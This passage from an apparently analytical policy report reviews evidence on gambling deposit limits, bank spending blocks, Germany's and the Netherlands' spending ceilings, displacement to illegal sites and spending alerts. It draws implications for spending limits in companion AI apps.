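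A surprising 18.4% of those who had no limit at the start said they had set a deposit limit within four weeks, whether or not they had received the messages. The researchers suspect that the opening survey's detailed questions about people's own betting had made them reconsider it. This is plausible but untested, because everyone in the trial took the survey. The 18.4% is also self-reported, while Heirene and Gainsbury's 0.71% came from company records, so the gap between the two figures is weak evidence that questionnaires lead people to set limits.

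### Who sets a limit

People who set a limit may already have decided to cut down. This problem, known as selection, can make a useless limit look very effective.

Suppose 1,000 customers each lose $100 a month, and 100 of them decide to cut their losses to $60 and succeed. Fifty of those 100 also set a $60 limit, but it never blocks a bet because they would have stopped there anyway. Their losses fall by $40 each. Among the 950 customers without a limit, 50 also cut their losses by $40, so the average fall in that group is about $2. The limit saves nobody any money, but a comparison of the two groups would make it appear to save each person who set one about $38 a month.

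Heirene and Gainsbury's spending results may also reflect customers' earlier decisions to gamble less. They compared 153 customers who had set a limit with 153 randomly chosen customers who hadn't, over the 90 days before and after. Among people who had previously lost around $530, losses fell by about $270 more for those with a limit. Among those who had lost around $990, there was no detectable difference, though this group was small. The researchers adjusted for how much people had gambled before, but this couldn't identify who had just decided to cut down. Fewer than 1% of recipients responded to the message about managing spending, and those who did may well have already made that decision.

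Selection can also make limits look useless or harmful. In the trial by Hing and colleagues, 39.5% of people classed as problem gamblers had a deposit limit at the start, compared with 18.4% of those with no gambling problem. A simple comparison would therefore show more gambling problems among people with limits, even if the limits were helping them. In the same trial, people who set a new deposit limit were more likely to increase the amount they deposited. Perhaps some of them set a limit because they noticed they were losing control of their betting.

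Randomisation solves the problem only if researchers compare everyone who received a prompt, including the many who ignored it, with everyone who didn't. But the effect then becomes tiny. In Heirene and Gainsbury's trial, the messages produced about six extra limits per 1,000 customers. Even if each of those limits had halved the customer's losses, the average loss across all 1,000 would have fallen by only about 0.3%. Gambling losses vary too much between people and from month to month for anyone to detect such a small change.

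So most trials of prompts provide little evidence about what a limit does once someone has it. The Finnish trial is more informative because its prompts are known to have increased the use of limits. Losses still didn't change. One explanation is that the extra limits were too high to affect them.

### Getting people to choose lower limits

Many voluntary limits are too high to restrain normal spending. In Hing and colleagues' larger survey, 37% of people with a deposit limit had set it to at least double their usual deposit. In the trial's opening survey, 54% had done so, and 14% had a limit at least ten times their usual deposit. In the larger survey, half the people with a limit had raised it in the past year.

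About a quarter of people with a deposit limit said that at least once a week it stopped them from depositing more, and more than 90% found it helpful for managing their betting. Even a limit set at double someone's usual deposit might prevent unusually heavy losses in one night.

Many gambling sites offer a list of possible limits, and the high figures on it can act as anchors, pulling people's choices towards them. In an earlier trial summarised in the Behavioural Insights Team's *Safer gambling tools* (2021), removing the high figures led people to set significantly lower limits. Customers who did not see those figures also deposited between 4% and 18% less, but this difference was not statistically significant, so it may have been due to chance.

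Asking people to think harder about their limit worked less well. In the Behavioural Insights Team's trial with bet365, inviting customers to choose a reason for their limit or write advice to another player reduced uptake and did not change deposits. The team suggests that the extra reading and choices put people off, or that thinking about their motives was unpleasant.

The customers who still set limits chose lower ones, but this may be another effect of selection. The trial assigned people to the designs at random, but customers then decided for themselves whether to set a limit. If the extra questions put off people who were only mildly interested, those who remained would have been more determined to cut down. Their limits would then be lower on average even if the exercise had changed nobody's mind.

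A companion app could easily use suggested amounts to lower or raise the limits customers set. A screen suggesting $20, $40 and $60 a month would probably lead to lower limits than one suggesting $200, $500 and $1,000, although no trial has tested this outside gambling. A law that only required apps to offer a limit would allow both screens.

### Limits at the bank

A spending limit on a bank account can cover every gambling company the customer pays from that account. British banks can recognise most card payments to gambling companies by a code that identifies the type of business. About 19 British financial firms let customers block these payments, and four of those also offer a monthly spending limit.

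The Behavioural Insights Team's *Can spending limits in a banking app support safer gambling?* (2023) describes an online experiment in which 6,049 British gamblers used a mock banking app as they would their own. One group could only block gambling payments, while the other four could choose between a block and a monthly limit. One of those four groups saw no suggested amount for the limit. For the other three, the limit started from £30, about 1% of a median household's income, which research associates with a low risk of harm. Two of these three groups also saw either how much they could save or how much they had been spending.

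Setting the starting figure at £30 reduced the average limit from £123 to about £91, mainly because around a third of people kept the £30 figure. Among people at higher risk of gambling harm, the median limit fell from £90 to between £30 and £48. The information about savings and past spending did not lower limits further.

Offering a limit also changed how many people used the block:

| | Only a block available | Block or limit available |
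|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk gamblers who used either tool | 22% | 34–39% |
| Lower-risk gamblers who chose the block | 22% | 12–14% |
| Higher-risk gamblers who used either tool | 37% | 35–40% |
| Higher-risk gamblers who chose the block | 37% | 17–21% |

Many lower-risk gamblers who would otherwise have used neither tool chose the limit. Hardly any higher-risk gamblers did the same, and about half of the higher-risk gamblers who would have blocked all gambling apparently chose a limit instead. A limit is worse than a block for someone who needs to stop, especially if the limit is £200 rather than £30.

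Whether this would hurt people in practice depends on how long they keep each tool. Someone might remove a block after a week but keep a limit for a year. The experiment could not test this because it involved no real money. Fewer than half the participants could correctly say what the limit did. Some of those who used neither tool said their choices didn't matter because the app wasn't real.

The next trial, which the Behavioural Insights Team reported in January 2026, took place at a real bank, Danske Bank. It included 9,701 customers who had recently spent more than £150 on gambling, after subtracting winnings, within about a month. A third received a message about the bank's free tools for managing gambling spending. Another third were asked in a message how much they thought they spent and told that most people underestimate it. The rest received nothing. The researchers left out customers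 who already had a block, partly because the earlier experiment suggested that hearing about limits might lead some of them to weaken their protection.

About 64% of recipients opened the message, but only 57 people in the whole trial set a new block or limit. Over the next 11 weeks, gambling deposits were 1.2% lower among customers who received the first message and 3.0% lower among those who received the second. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the result for the second message was compatible with anything from a 9.9% fall to a 3.9% rise.

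Customers had to call or send a secure message to set up either tool, which probably discouraged people. Between 19% and 31% of those who clicked through for more information set one up, so many more customers might have done so with a simple button in the app. However, customers set up only 57 new tools, so the trial provides almost no evidence about whether bank limits reduce gambling. The South Australian government has also commissioned research on bank blocks and limits, Deloitte Access Economics' *Gambling Spending Limits Study*.

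Bank limits miss some gambling spending. The Danske Bank tools did not cover cash, bank transfers or money that customers had first moved to an online wallet such as PayPal, and customers could also use an account at another bank. Bank limits would miss much more spending on companion AI, because no payment code identifies companion apps. When customers pay through Apple's or Google's app store, the bank can't tell a gift for a chatbot from a subscription to a fitness app. The app stores would be better placed to apply a limit across several companion apps.

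### Whether to make limits compulsory

One argument for voluntary limits is that adults should decide how to spend their own money. A voluntary limit helps people keep to a plan without restricting anyone who doesn't want help. About three in four people in the experiment with 6,049 gamblers wanted their bank to offer voluntary limits, and the most common reason for choosing a limit over a block was to keep gambling on a budget. A compulsory limit could annoy many people who gamble without trouble, and some might move to companies that don't require one.

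Critics are partly right that voluntary limits miss the people who need them most. High-risk gamblers are more likely than others to set a limit, but most of those in Hing and colleagues' surveys had no deposit limit. In the banking experiment, 44% of the high-risk gamblers who used neither tool said they didn't need to restrict their gambling. They may have been wrong, or they may have disagreed with the questionnaire's definition of a problem. Either way, a message inviting them to set a limit is unlikely to change their minds.

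Companies also have reasons to prefer a voluntary system that few people use. Whetton and colleagues found that venue managers generally supported YourPlay, in part because it might prevent compulsory limits or a $1 maximum bet. The managers may also have liked the idea itself. But when a company supports a voluntary tool, regulators should check how many customers manage to use it and try signing up themselves, as the evaluators did. Companion app companies would face the same conflict of interest.

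Requiring everyone to choose a limit would not be enough. Players at the Melbourne casino had to set a limit to use the unrestricted machines, but they could choose any amount, and the typical limit was $50,000 a day. These were unusually heavy gamblers, and most people would probably choose a lower limit. Norway's ceiling rules out limits that high. Hing and colleagues propose a similar restriction for Australia, either a reasonable maximum or a check on what the customer can afford, along with a single limit across all of a person's betting accounts.

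A less intrusive option is to start every customer on a low limit and let them raise it after a delay. This would give some protection to people who don't care what their limit is, while people who want to spend more could still do so. The banking experiment suggests that many would keep the starting limit, at least when no real money is at stake. A gambling or companion AI company could easily test this by randomly assigning new customers different starting limits and comparing what everyone in each group spent. Because every customer would begin with a limit, the trial would avoid the low uptake that has made the other trials hard to interpret.

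## Germany and the Netherlands: spending ceilings and gambling that moves elsewhere

A spending limit at one company is easy to get around because the customer can open an account with another. Online gamblers already have about 2.5 licensed accounts on average, according to *Measurement of effects on online gambling* (2026), an evaluation by Ksa, the Dutch gambling regulator.

Most European countries leave this gap open. Marionneau, Luoma and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-setting in online gambling*, compared the law in 30 European countries in autumn 2024. They found that 27 had some form of limit on online gambling, and that 11 made at least some limits compulsory. Ireland, Luxembourg and Poland had none. Belgium capped deposits at €200 a week at each operator, so a customer with accounts at five operators could deposit €1,000 a week. Germany was the only country with one limit covering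 several licensed operators. In Norway and Finland, state-controlled companies ran most legal gambling, so limits could cover it with a much simpler system.

### Germany's central limit file

Germany's 16 states introduced the limit in a joint gambling treaty that took effect in July 2021. When a customer registers with a licensed site, the operator must ask the customer to set a monthly deposit limit of €1 to €1,000, according to SBC News (2023), a gambling trade publication. A customer who already has a limit from another site can keep it.

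A central file then holds that limit for all connected operators. If a customer chooses €400 and deposits €250 at a betting site, they can deposit only €150 more that month across all licensed sites, including those that offer slots. A second file stops people from gambling with two operators at the same time and makes them wait five minutes when they switch.

Customers who want to deposit more than €1,000 need an exception. According to SBC News' *GGL plans for LUGAS expansion as lead evidence provider of German gambling* (2026), the operator must apply for it with documents showing the source of the customer's money, and the new limit can be up to €10,000 a month. The *Zwischenbericht der Länder zur Evaluation gemäß § 32 GlüStV 2021* (2024), the German states' official interim review of the treaty, also mentions increases to €30,000.

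How strict the ceiling is depends on the checks behind these exceptions. In the interim review, the states' expert advisory board objects to operators relying on a credit score alone, because a score doesn't show what someone can afford to lose. The journalists' group Investigate Europe later accused the states of secretly agreeing to let operators use lighter checks, SBC News (2025) reported. Several court cases now concern what counts as proof, according to a briefing for operators by MGT.

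The system also took a long time to cover the market. The central files started running in July 2021, but sports betting companies raised data protection objections and connected only in the second half of 2022. Most of them began reporting increased limits only after the regulator intervened in May 2023. By 2025 the system covered more than 60 operators and about five million players.

A monthly limit does not slow the losses it allows. In July 2026 the German regulator, the GGL, let operators raise the maximum stake on online slots from €1 to €5 for customers who have never been on the national self-exclusion register. According to an open letter published by Glücksspielsucht NRW (2026), someone playing at €5 a spin would lose €1,000 in just over two hours on average. At €1 a spin, the same loss would take about five times as long.

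### What is known about the German limit

Nobody has yet shown whether the German limit reduces harm. The interim review concluded in January 2024 that it was too early to judge, partly because the betting companies had joined late. The final report is due on 31 December 2026, and the University of Bremen is studying the online protection measures for it. The researchers have no good period for comparison because the treaty that introduced the limit also made it possible to license online slots and poker across the country.

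The advisory board thinks the limit is useful in principle but €1,000 is too high. It cites research in which people with gambling disorders spent far less than that in an average month. A €1,000 ceiling would not affect many of them unless they chose a lower limit themselves.

A newer review of 42 international studies is more positive about limits in general. It finds good evidence for financial limits, self-exclusion and personalised feedback, according to *Newsletter August 2026* (2026) from Forschungsstelle Glücksspiel, a research centre at the University of Hohenheim. This evidence doesn't show whether a €1,000 ceiling works, because a limit that someone picks to fit their budget differs from a ceiling most people never reach.

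The most detailed evidence on German players comes from *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data*. In February 2022, an online slots operator surveyed 1,000 of its customers, and the researchers matched the answers to account records. About 62% felt positive about the €1,000 maximum. Those who disliked it had deposited more in the previous month.

The survey also shows that gamblers' own accounts can be unreliable. About 60% said they had reached the maximum, but the records showed only 7.6% had ever deposited €1,000 in a month with this operator. Some of the others may have reached it across several sites, and many were probably thinking of their own, lower limit.

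Of the 605 customers who said they had reached the maximum, 253 said they kept gambling. Of these, 51 said they went to other sites that followed the German rules, 48 to sites that did not, and 15 to physical venues. More than half named none of these. With a complete central file, customers who had really reached the maximum could not have made new deposits at other sites that followed the rules. But sports betting companies had not yet connected to it, and some customers may have had money left in other accounts. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how the full system works now.

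Estimates of unlicensed gambling are even less certain. A study for the regulator put revenue from unlicensed online gambling at €547 million in 2024, up 17% in a year, according to Focus Gaming News' *German gambling regulator shines light on growing black market in new report*. The study put the licensed share of the market at 77%, but critics cited by SBC News put it below 50%. Slides by the journalist Schumann (2026) cite the data company H2's estimate of about €9 billion for Germany's illegal market. They also cite an H2 estimate of €6.2 billion for all of Europe, so the two figures can't measure the same thing.

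Gambling companies blame the growth of unlicensed sites on the restrictions. According to a study quoted by SBC News (2026), player protection measures are pushing high-value gambling towards unregulated sites, but this finding isn't specific to the deposit limit. The €1 maximum stake could have been just as important. The increase to €5 may help to separate their effects. If heavy gamblers return to licensed sites while the deposit limit stays at €1,000, the stake was probably a large part of the problem.

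### The Dutch thresholds

The Netherlands chose thresholds that trigger a conversation or a check, and set them lower for young adults. Each operator has applied the thresholds separately since 1 October 2024.

| What happens | Aged 24 and over | Under 24 |
|---|---|---|
| The customer must contact the operator to set a higher deposit limit | Above €350 a month | Above €150 a month |
| The operator should block further deposits unless the customer can afford them | Net deposits above €700 a month | Net deposits above €300 a month |

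The first threshold applies to the limit a customer chooses. Customers must also be able to enter their limit on a page with no advertising and no pre-filled amounts, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Measures introduced to ensure better protection for online gamblers* (2024). This prevents operators from using on-screen suggestions to steer people towards high limits.

The second threshold applies to customers' actual net deposits. A customer who passes €700 should be unable to deposit again until the next calendar month, but the operator can lift the block after checking that the customer can afford more. In 2026 the regulator, Ksa, clarified that operators must base this check on regular income, not savings. Otherwise a customer could pass the check using savings and then lose them gambling.

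Ksa compared the months before October 2024 with the months after, using records from 29 operators:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly loss per account | €116 | €81 |
| Accounts losing more than €1,000 a month | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Share of operators' revenue from those accounts | 74% | 21% |
| Accounts above the net deposit threshold | 9.7% | 2.2% in March 2025 |
| Monthly Google searches for the top 100 illegal sites | 765,000 | 941,000 |

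Ksa had no comparison group, but the rules very probably caused most of the change in these accounts. Large losses became rarer as soon as the rules started, three months before a gambling tax rise that might also have affected the market. More accounts than before lost about €300 or €700 a month, as a block at those amounts would produce. The share above the threshold fell again after Ksa criticised operators' affordability checks in February 2025. Among young adults, that share fell from 12% to 1.9%, according to SBC News (2025).

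The rules also changed the limits people chose. Before October 2024, the vast majority of new customers set a limit above €350, or €150 for young adults, but afterwards fewer than half did. Customers could still get a higher limit by contacting the operator, so even this small obstacle seems to have put many of them off.

### Several accounts, one gambler

These results describe accounts, and Ksa cannot link the accounts that one person holds with different operators. Suppose someone used to lose €1,400 a month at one site and now loses €700 at each of two. That person's average loss per account halves and an account with a very high loss disappears from the statistics, but the person still loses €1,400 a month.

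Some people have probably done this. The number of active accounts grew by 1.1% a month before the rules and by 2.3% a month afterwards. Ksa found at first that the number of accounts per player had hardly changed. But by the second half of 2025, the number of accounts used each month had risen from 1.29 million to 1.38 million, and Ksa thought the deposit threshold was the likely reason, according to Focus Gaming News' *Dutch gambling figures suggests protection measures may have hurt channeling*.

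Two other figures avoid the problem of split accounts, and both show a smaller improvement. Licensed operators' total revenue was 16% lower in May 2025 than in September 2024, while the average loss per account fell by about 30%. Ksa's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen*, which allows for multiple accounts, estimates that losses per person fell by about 18%, from €146 a month in the second half of 2024 to €119 in the first half of 2025. The full effect could be larger, because the new rules already applied for half of the earlier period.

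A gambler with an account at each of the 29 operators in the Netherlands could still make net deposits of €20,300 a month without triggering an affordability check. In Germany, the same person would need an exception to deposit more than €1,000 a month. The Dutch government plans to close this gap with a central system for deposit and stake limits.

### Did Dutch gamblers move to illegal sites?

About 93% of Dutch gamblers used only licensed sites in early 2025, and about 91% did in the second half of the year. But Ksa estimates that only 53% of the money gamblers spent in the second half went to licensed operators.

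The legal share can fall even if nobody moves to illegal sites, though. Suppose people lose €100 million at legal sites and €50 million at illegal ones, so the legal share is 67%. If new rules reduce legal losses to €70 million and illegal losses stay the same, the legal share drops to 58%. Ksa gives lower losses at legal sites as one explanation for the Dutch decline.

The 23% rise in searches for illegal sites is better evidence that some gambling moved, since people who simply gamble less have no reason to look for them. Ksa concluded that the illegal market had grown, but could not say by how much, or how much of the growth was due to the new rules.

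### What gamblers say and what they do

The Gambling Commission's *Key findings* reports a survey of 2,007 people in Britain. Of those asked about a fixed limit that would be the same for every customer, 23% said they would spread their gambling across several accounts and 13% said they would close their account. For a mandatory limit whose amount customers could choose, the figures were 15% and 7%.

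The 23% is a poor estimate of how much spending would move. It counts people rather than money, and many of them might never reach the limit. Some respondents could also have used the question to object to the fixed limit, which half of those surveyed ranked last among four options. The question also concerned a limit at one company, whereas a central file like Germany's would prevent people from getting around the limit by opening accounts with other licensed companies.

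Finland has better evidence because researchers there could see what people did. *The effects of limiting access to gambling* (Buri, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2025) used records from Veikkaus, the state gambling monopoly, which identifies most of its players. The study compared people who had played in shops and bars that closed their gambling machines in 2022 and 2023 with machine players whose usual places kept theirs.

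The affected players' total stakes fell by 5.9%, and their stakes on machines fell by 15.5%. About two thirds of the money they would have bet on the closed machines went into other machines. On average, they did not clearly switch to other kinds of gambling. The heaviest-spending fifth moved some money to other games, but their total stakes also fell.

The researchers found a similar pattern during the pandemic. In the winter of 2020–21, Central Finland closed its machines while neighbouring North Savo kept them open. The closures reduced gambling in Central Finland by around 40%. Some of the money moved to other gambling in shops and venues, but the researchers detected no move to Veikkaus's online games. When the machines reopened, gambling returned to the same trend as in North Savo.

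Neither comparison includes foreign websites, which account for about half of online gambling in Finland and are especially popular with heavy gamblers. During the pandemic closures, Google searches for online casinos were no higher in Central Finland than in North Savo, which suggests that few people moved to foreign sites. But searches are a weak measure of how much money moved, because a handful of heavy gamblers could take a lot of money to foreign sites without adding many searches.

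Closing a machine also differs from limiting a person's spending, because the gambler can walk to the next machine. A limit across all machines would still apply there. But a limit mainly affects people who have already spent a lot, and in Finland those people were the most inclined to switch.

### How much displacement would cancel the benefit

A limit can still help when some of the blocked spending moves elsewhere. If a gambler who would have lost €1,500 this month reaches a €1,000 limit and then loses €200 at an unlicensed site, they have still lost €300 less than they would have without the limit. If losses at unlicensed sites are as harmful as losses at licensed ones, the benefit disappears only when the gambler loses the full €500 elsewhere.

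Unlicensed sites may do more harm per euro, for instance because they ignore self-exclusion or refuse to pay out winnings. If each euro lost there does twice as much harm as a euro lost on a licensed site, a spending limit no longer reduces total harm once half the blocked spending moves to unlicensed sites. In general, this break-even share is 1 divided by the relative harm per euro.

The calculation is less favourable if people leave licensed sites altogether, because then the first €1,000 moves as well as the last €500. Suppose everyone affected would have lost €1,500 and a share *q* of them leave. If each euro lost at an unlicensed site is *h* times as harmful, the benefit disappears when:

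1,000 × (1 − *q*) + 1,500 × *h* × *q* = 1,500

| Harm per euro at unlicensed sites | Share of blocked spending that must move | Share of affected gamblers who must leave entirely |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 67% | 40% |
| 2 times | 50% | 25% |
| 3 times | 33% | 14% |

So the objection that gamblers will go elsewhere is strongest when a strict limit drives heavy gamblers out of the licensed market completely. Nobody has measured the relative harm, and the calculation assumes that harm rises in proportion to losses. But the last €500 a gambler loses may be the rent money, and preventing that loss would then do more good than the calculation assumes.

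The Dutch figures allow a rough check of whether gambling moved to illegal sites. Young adults lost €66 million in the first half of 2025, or 11% of the total, so licensed operators were taking about €100 million a month. If that was 16% less than before, their revenue had fallen by about €19 million a month. If their share of all spending was 53%, illegal sites were taking about €89 million a month. If illegal spending had grown by 23%, as searches did, the increase would be about €17 million a month, almost as much as the fall in licensed operators' revenue.

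The Dutch data therefore can't rule out near-complete displacement, but they don't show that the money moved. The figures come from different months, searches may rise faster or slower than spending, and illegal sites might have grown without the new rules. Because so few players left the legal market, near-complete displacement would have to involve a small number of heavy gamblers, which is possible given that 3.9% of accounts used to provide 74% of the revenue.

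The Finnish result suggests by analogy that spending blocked in one companion app would go mainly to similar apps, if it went anywhere. A limit across all companion apps would prevent this, but a system like Germany's would require every company to identify its customers and report their payments to a central file. That file would record who pays for a chatbot relationship, so the privacy objection that German betting companies raised would be much harder to dismiss.

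## Spending alerts: what happens when gamblers are told how much they have lost

A spending alert shows customers how much they have spent, or how close they are to their limit, but does not stop them from gambling. It therefore gives them no reason to move to an unlicensed site. However, an alert works only if it changes customers' minds, and it has rarely done so in trials on real gambling sites.

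### What an alert can change

An alert can correct a mistaken belief about past spending, or interrupt someone long enough for them to reconsider. In the earlier example of present bias, a companion app user made a purchase because a later cost of 30, weighted by 0.7, felt like 21, less than the immediate pleasure of 25. Telling the user that the cost is 30 makes no difference if they already knew. But suppose they have lost track of earlier purchases and another one would leave them unable to pay a bill, making the true cost 40. Once they know this, the cost feels like 28, more than the pleasure of 25, and they decide not to buy.

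Correcting a user's belief about the cost can also increase spending. A user who believes the cost is 40 and learns that it is only 30 will now buy. *Use and impact of government-mandated activity statements for online gambling in Australia* (Gainsbury, Chandrakumar and Heirene, 2025) summarises a 2017 study by Wohl, Davis and Hollingshead in which Canadian gamblers learned how much they had won or lost over three months. Those who had lost more than they thought bet less over the next three months, and those who had lost less than they thought bet more. Only 31% of the original participants stayed in the study, so the size of either effect is uncertain.

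Some alerts appear when a customer has used a certain share of a limit or lost a certain amount. Others appear after a period of use, like the two-hour reminder in China's rules for companion AI, or arrive as a regular statement. An alert may give a plain figure, a comparison with other customers or a warning. Alerts during play appear just before people spend more, when they may be in no mood to read them. A monthly statement arrives when they are calmer, but perhaps days before their next bet.

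### Norway's reminder at 80% of the limit

When Norsk Tipping made its customers choose a monthly loss limit, it also began sending them a reminder once they had lost 80% of it. The reminder linked to a page showing how much they could still lose that month. *The effect of loss-limit reminders on gambling behavior* (Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths, 2018) examined 54,002 customers who had chosen a limit by the end of 2016. Between January and March 2017, 7,884 of them received at least one reminder.

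The researchers matched recipients with customers who had received no reminder. Matches had to be of the same sex and age group and play the same types of game. The amount they had bet in those three months and their expected losses both had to be within 10% of the recipient's. The researchers found matches for 4,692 recipients, about 17 each on average, and then looked at everyone's betting from May to July.

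In 63% of comparisons, the customer who received the reminder cut their betting by more, or raised it by less, than the matched customers did. On average, betting rose in both groups, by 9% among recipients and by 38% among the matched customers. If the reminder caused the whole difference, it made recipients' later betting about 21% lower than it would otherwise have been.

The reminder probably did not cause all of the difference in later betting. Suppose two customers each lose NOK 900 in March, one with a limit of NOK 1,000 and the other with a limit of NOK 5,000. Only the first has reached 80% of the limit, so only the first gets a reminder. In May the first can lose at most NOK 1,000, while the second can lose up to NOK 5,000, so the second customer's betting has more room to grow even if nobody reads the reminder. People who choose low limits may also be more cautious. Auer and colleagues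 acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of the reminder from the effect of the chosen limit. Matching can only even out differences that researchers measure and use. If Norsk Tipping had withheld the reminder from a random half of the people who reached 80%, the two halves would have had similar limits and levels of caution.

Some of the 63% could also come from the method alone. The researchers compared each recipient with the average of the matched customers, and assumed that without any effect the recipient would be below that average half the time. But a few gamblers bet far more than everyone else, which pulls the average above what most customers bet. For example, if nine of ten similar customers bet 80 and one bets 480, the average is 120, and nine of the ten are below it.

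The study also provides little evidence about heavy gamblers. Nearly all of them received a reminder at some point, so there was no suitable comparison group. The 7,884 recipients had bet an average of NOK 36,913 in three months, but those who could be matched with similar non-recipients had bet an average of only NOK 6,035. Even among the matched recipients, the reminder had no detectable effect on the tenth with the largest losses, 38% of whom had raised their limit at least once in three months.

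Norsk Tipping funded the research, and Auer and Griffiths both advise gambling companies on social responsibility. These ties add to the case for an independent randomised trial, though they aren't a reason to dismiss the study.

### Messages during play

In a 2013 laboratory experiment by Stewart and Wohl, gamblers who saw a pop-up when they reached their limit were more likely to keep to it. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* reviews a 2019 study by Hollingshead, Wohl and Santesso, in which people playing a virtual gaming machine were no better at keeping to their limits when the pop-up also gave feedback on their own gambling. The same review describes an experiment in which players took a quiz about their spending and were then told the correct figure. Their estimates became more accurate, but they didn't spend less. Perhaps pop-ups help by reminding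 people that they set a limit, and the added detail makes little difference.

On real gambling sites, pop-ups have stopped very few people. One site introduced a message after 1,000 slot games in a row. Of the sessions that got that far, about 5 in 10,000 ended there before the change and about 45 in 10,000 afterwards. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot machine pop-up* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) reports on a version that compared players with others and invited them to reflect on their own play. Players stopped after seeing it in 1.39% of these long sessions, compared with 0.67% for the simpler message.

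*Do Behaviorally Informed Pop-up Messages Curb Problematic Gambling Behavior?* (Danish Competition and Consumer Authority, 2023) found no benefit from the messages. A casino site and a betting site randomly assigned 14,153 customers to different messages or to none. The table shows how the total amount bet changed compared with customers who saw no message.

| Message | Site | All customers | Highest-betting quarter |
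|---|---|---|---|
| Summary after each hour of play | Casino | +4.5% | −9.7% |
| Tips on healthy gambling | Casino | +0.3% | −0.8% |
| Warning about heavy and rising play | Casino | +8.9% | −3.0% |
| Summary after each hour of play | Betting | +2.1% | −3.9% |
| Tips on healthy gambling | Betting | +5.5% | +8.3% |
| Fortnightly statement of results | Betting | +4.6% | −11.4% |

Only the 8.9% rise was statistically significant. That figure covers everyone assigned to the group, but the site showed the warning only to customers whose play was already high and had jumped by 70% in a week. With this many comparisons, one such result could also easily be chance, so it doesn't establish that the warning backfired.

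The figures for the highest-betting quarter look better, but each group on the betting site had only about 200 such customers, so even an 11.4% fall could have been due to chance. The trial makes a large benefit across all customers unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a modest one among heavy gamblers.

The sites made the messages easy to dismiss and kept them off payment pages because the researchers wanted to test the effect of the information, separate from the effect of being interrupted. The researchers suspect that many players never took the messages in. A message shown just before a deposit might work better, though some of its effect would then come from adding a step to the deposit.

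An earlier randomised trial at Norsk Tipping was more encouraging. Auer and Griffiths reported in 2016 that all five groups of online players who received feedback gambled less than a group that received none. Showing players how they compared with others did not clearly work better than showing them their own results. The feedback covered six months of losses, which may have surprised people more than a summary of the last hour would. However, the feedback did not reduce spending among the casino players who spent the most.

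### General safer-gambling messages

Many gambling sites show messages that contain no personal figures and point customers towards limits and other help. In August 2025 the Behavioural Insights Team tested three such messages on 4,532 British gamblers. *GPRU Safer Gambling Messaging Trial* (Bokobza, Faluvegi and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned them to a mock gambling site with no message, a message adapted from a real company, or one of two new messages. Both new messages used a rollercoaster comparison to present safety tools as normal for everybody, and one also asked people to reflect on their own gambling.

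On average, people put their likelihood of taking a protective step in the next three months, such as setting a limit, at 21.1% when they saw no message and 24.5% when they saw one of the new messages. The new messages were not clearly better than the company's. The increase came from people with no sign of a gambling problem. Among those at some risk, the likelihood was already about 33%, and no message changed it significantly.

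About 14% to 17% of people who saw a message left without choosing a game, compared with about 8% of those who saw none. Those who saw a message and still chose a game staked about as much as they would have without it. All the money was hypothetical, and the participants had come to answer a survey, so they lost nothing by leaving.

Only 42% to 55% of people remembered seeing a message about safer gambling, even on a mock site with none of the usual promotions. One participant wrote that the message "looks like a cookie bar rather than anything worth reading".

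### Regular statements

A statement shows the total over weeks or months, which people often misremember. The evidence for statements looked good until researchers checked real accounts.

BETA, the Australian government's behavioural economics team, tested two statement designs with about 1,500 people who bet "lab dollars" in a virtual horse-racing game (Medical Xpress, 2021). Those who saw a statement bet less. In the team's report, *Better Choices*, 91% of participants said they would like to receive statements in real life.

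The Behavioural Insights Team then ran a similar experiment with 5,463 British gamblers, who played a slot game for small sums they had earned in the study. In *How do activity statements impact gambling behaviour?* (2023), people who saw any of four statements bet £5.87 on average, 2% less than the £5.99 bet by those who saw none. The statements improved recall much more, reducing the average error in remembering total bets from £5.06 to £3.63. They appeared immediately after each round of play, which is about the most favourable timing possible.

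Since July 2022, Australian online betting companies have had to email a monthly statement to every active customer. Gainsbury and colleagues surveyed 1,647 customers of two betting sites and obtained their account records. About 57% said they opened the statements at least sometimes. Of those who opened them and answered a question about their effect, 17.6% said they gambled less as a result and 0.8% said they gambled more.

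The records don't show this reduction. The researchers followed more than 9,000 regular customers around four statement dates in late 2023 and found no significant change in the number of bets or the amount deposited. People who read their statements more often were also no better at recalling what they had spent.

The study could have missed a real effect. By late 2023 customers had been receiving statements for more than a year, and the researchers had no records from before the first one, so they would not have seen a gradual decline or a sharp one in 2022. The companies also couldn't tell who had opened the emails, so any change among readers would be diluted by everyone else. Still, if 17.6% of readers had cut down substantially, their recall might at least have been better. Each statement covers only one company, so a person with three accounts has to add up the figures from three emails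 to learn their total losses.

### Who responds, and for how long

Alerts seem to have the least effect on the people who lose the most. Both Norwegian studies found no reduction in their highest-spending groups. In Australia, customers with serious gambling problems were less likely to open their statements. Another study in the review found that people who showed signs of a gambling problem were more likely to turn off a feedback tool.

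Some evidence points the other way. BETA's statements had a larger effect on people with moderate gambling problems, and at-risk Australians who did read their statements were more likely than others to say they had cut down. This fits the idea that alerts help people who have lost track of their spending but can still act on the information, while people who already know they are losing too much need something stronger.

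Little is known about how long any benefit lasts. People may respond less to a message the more often they see it, an effect called habituation, but none of these trials measured it directly. Both sites in the Danish trial had already been showing customers the hourly summary, and customers who stopped receiving it did not bet significantly more. They may have learned to click it away, or it may never have worked. Outside gambling, Hurley, O'Shea and colleagues (2025), in *Fluctuations in mHealth engagement following receipt of goal-discrepant feedback messages*, note that people's engagement with digital tools for changing behaviour often drops steeply over time.

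Norway's reminder may keep its effect longer than an hourly pop-up because a customer can receive it at most once a month. Recipients were still betting less than the customers they were matched with two to four months after the reminder period, although the differences in limits could also explain this. A company could test whether customers get used to alerts by randomly varying how often they receive them and following them for a year.

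In a companion app, an alert would probably make a few users stop or spend slightly less. It costs little and most people seem to welcome it, but it should not be the main protection for the heaviest spenders.

### When the alert shows what is left

An alert that shows a remaining balance may encourage people to spend it. Suppose a companion app user who usually spends $30 a month has a limit of $100, and on the 25th a message says that $70 is left. The user might feel reassured, or even see the $70 as an allowance that will go to waste at the end of the month. This is plausible given the Canadian gamblers who bet more after learning that they had lost less than they thought, but none of these trials compared "you have spent $30" with "you have $70 left".

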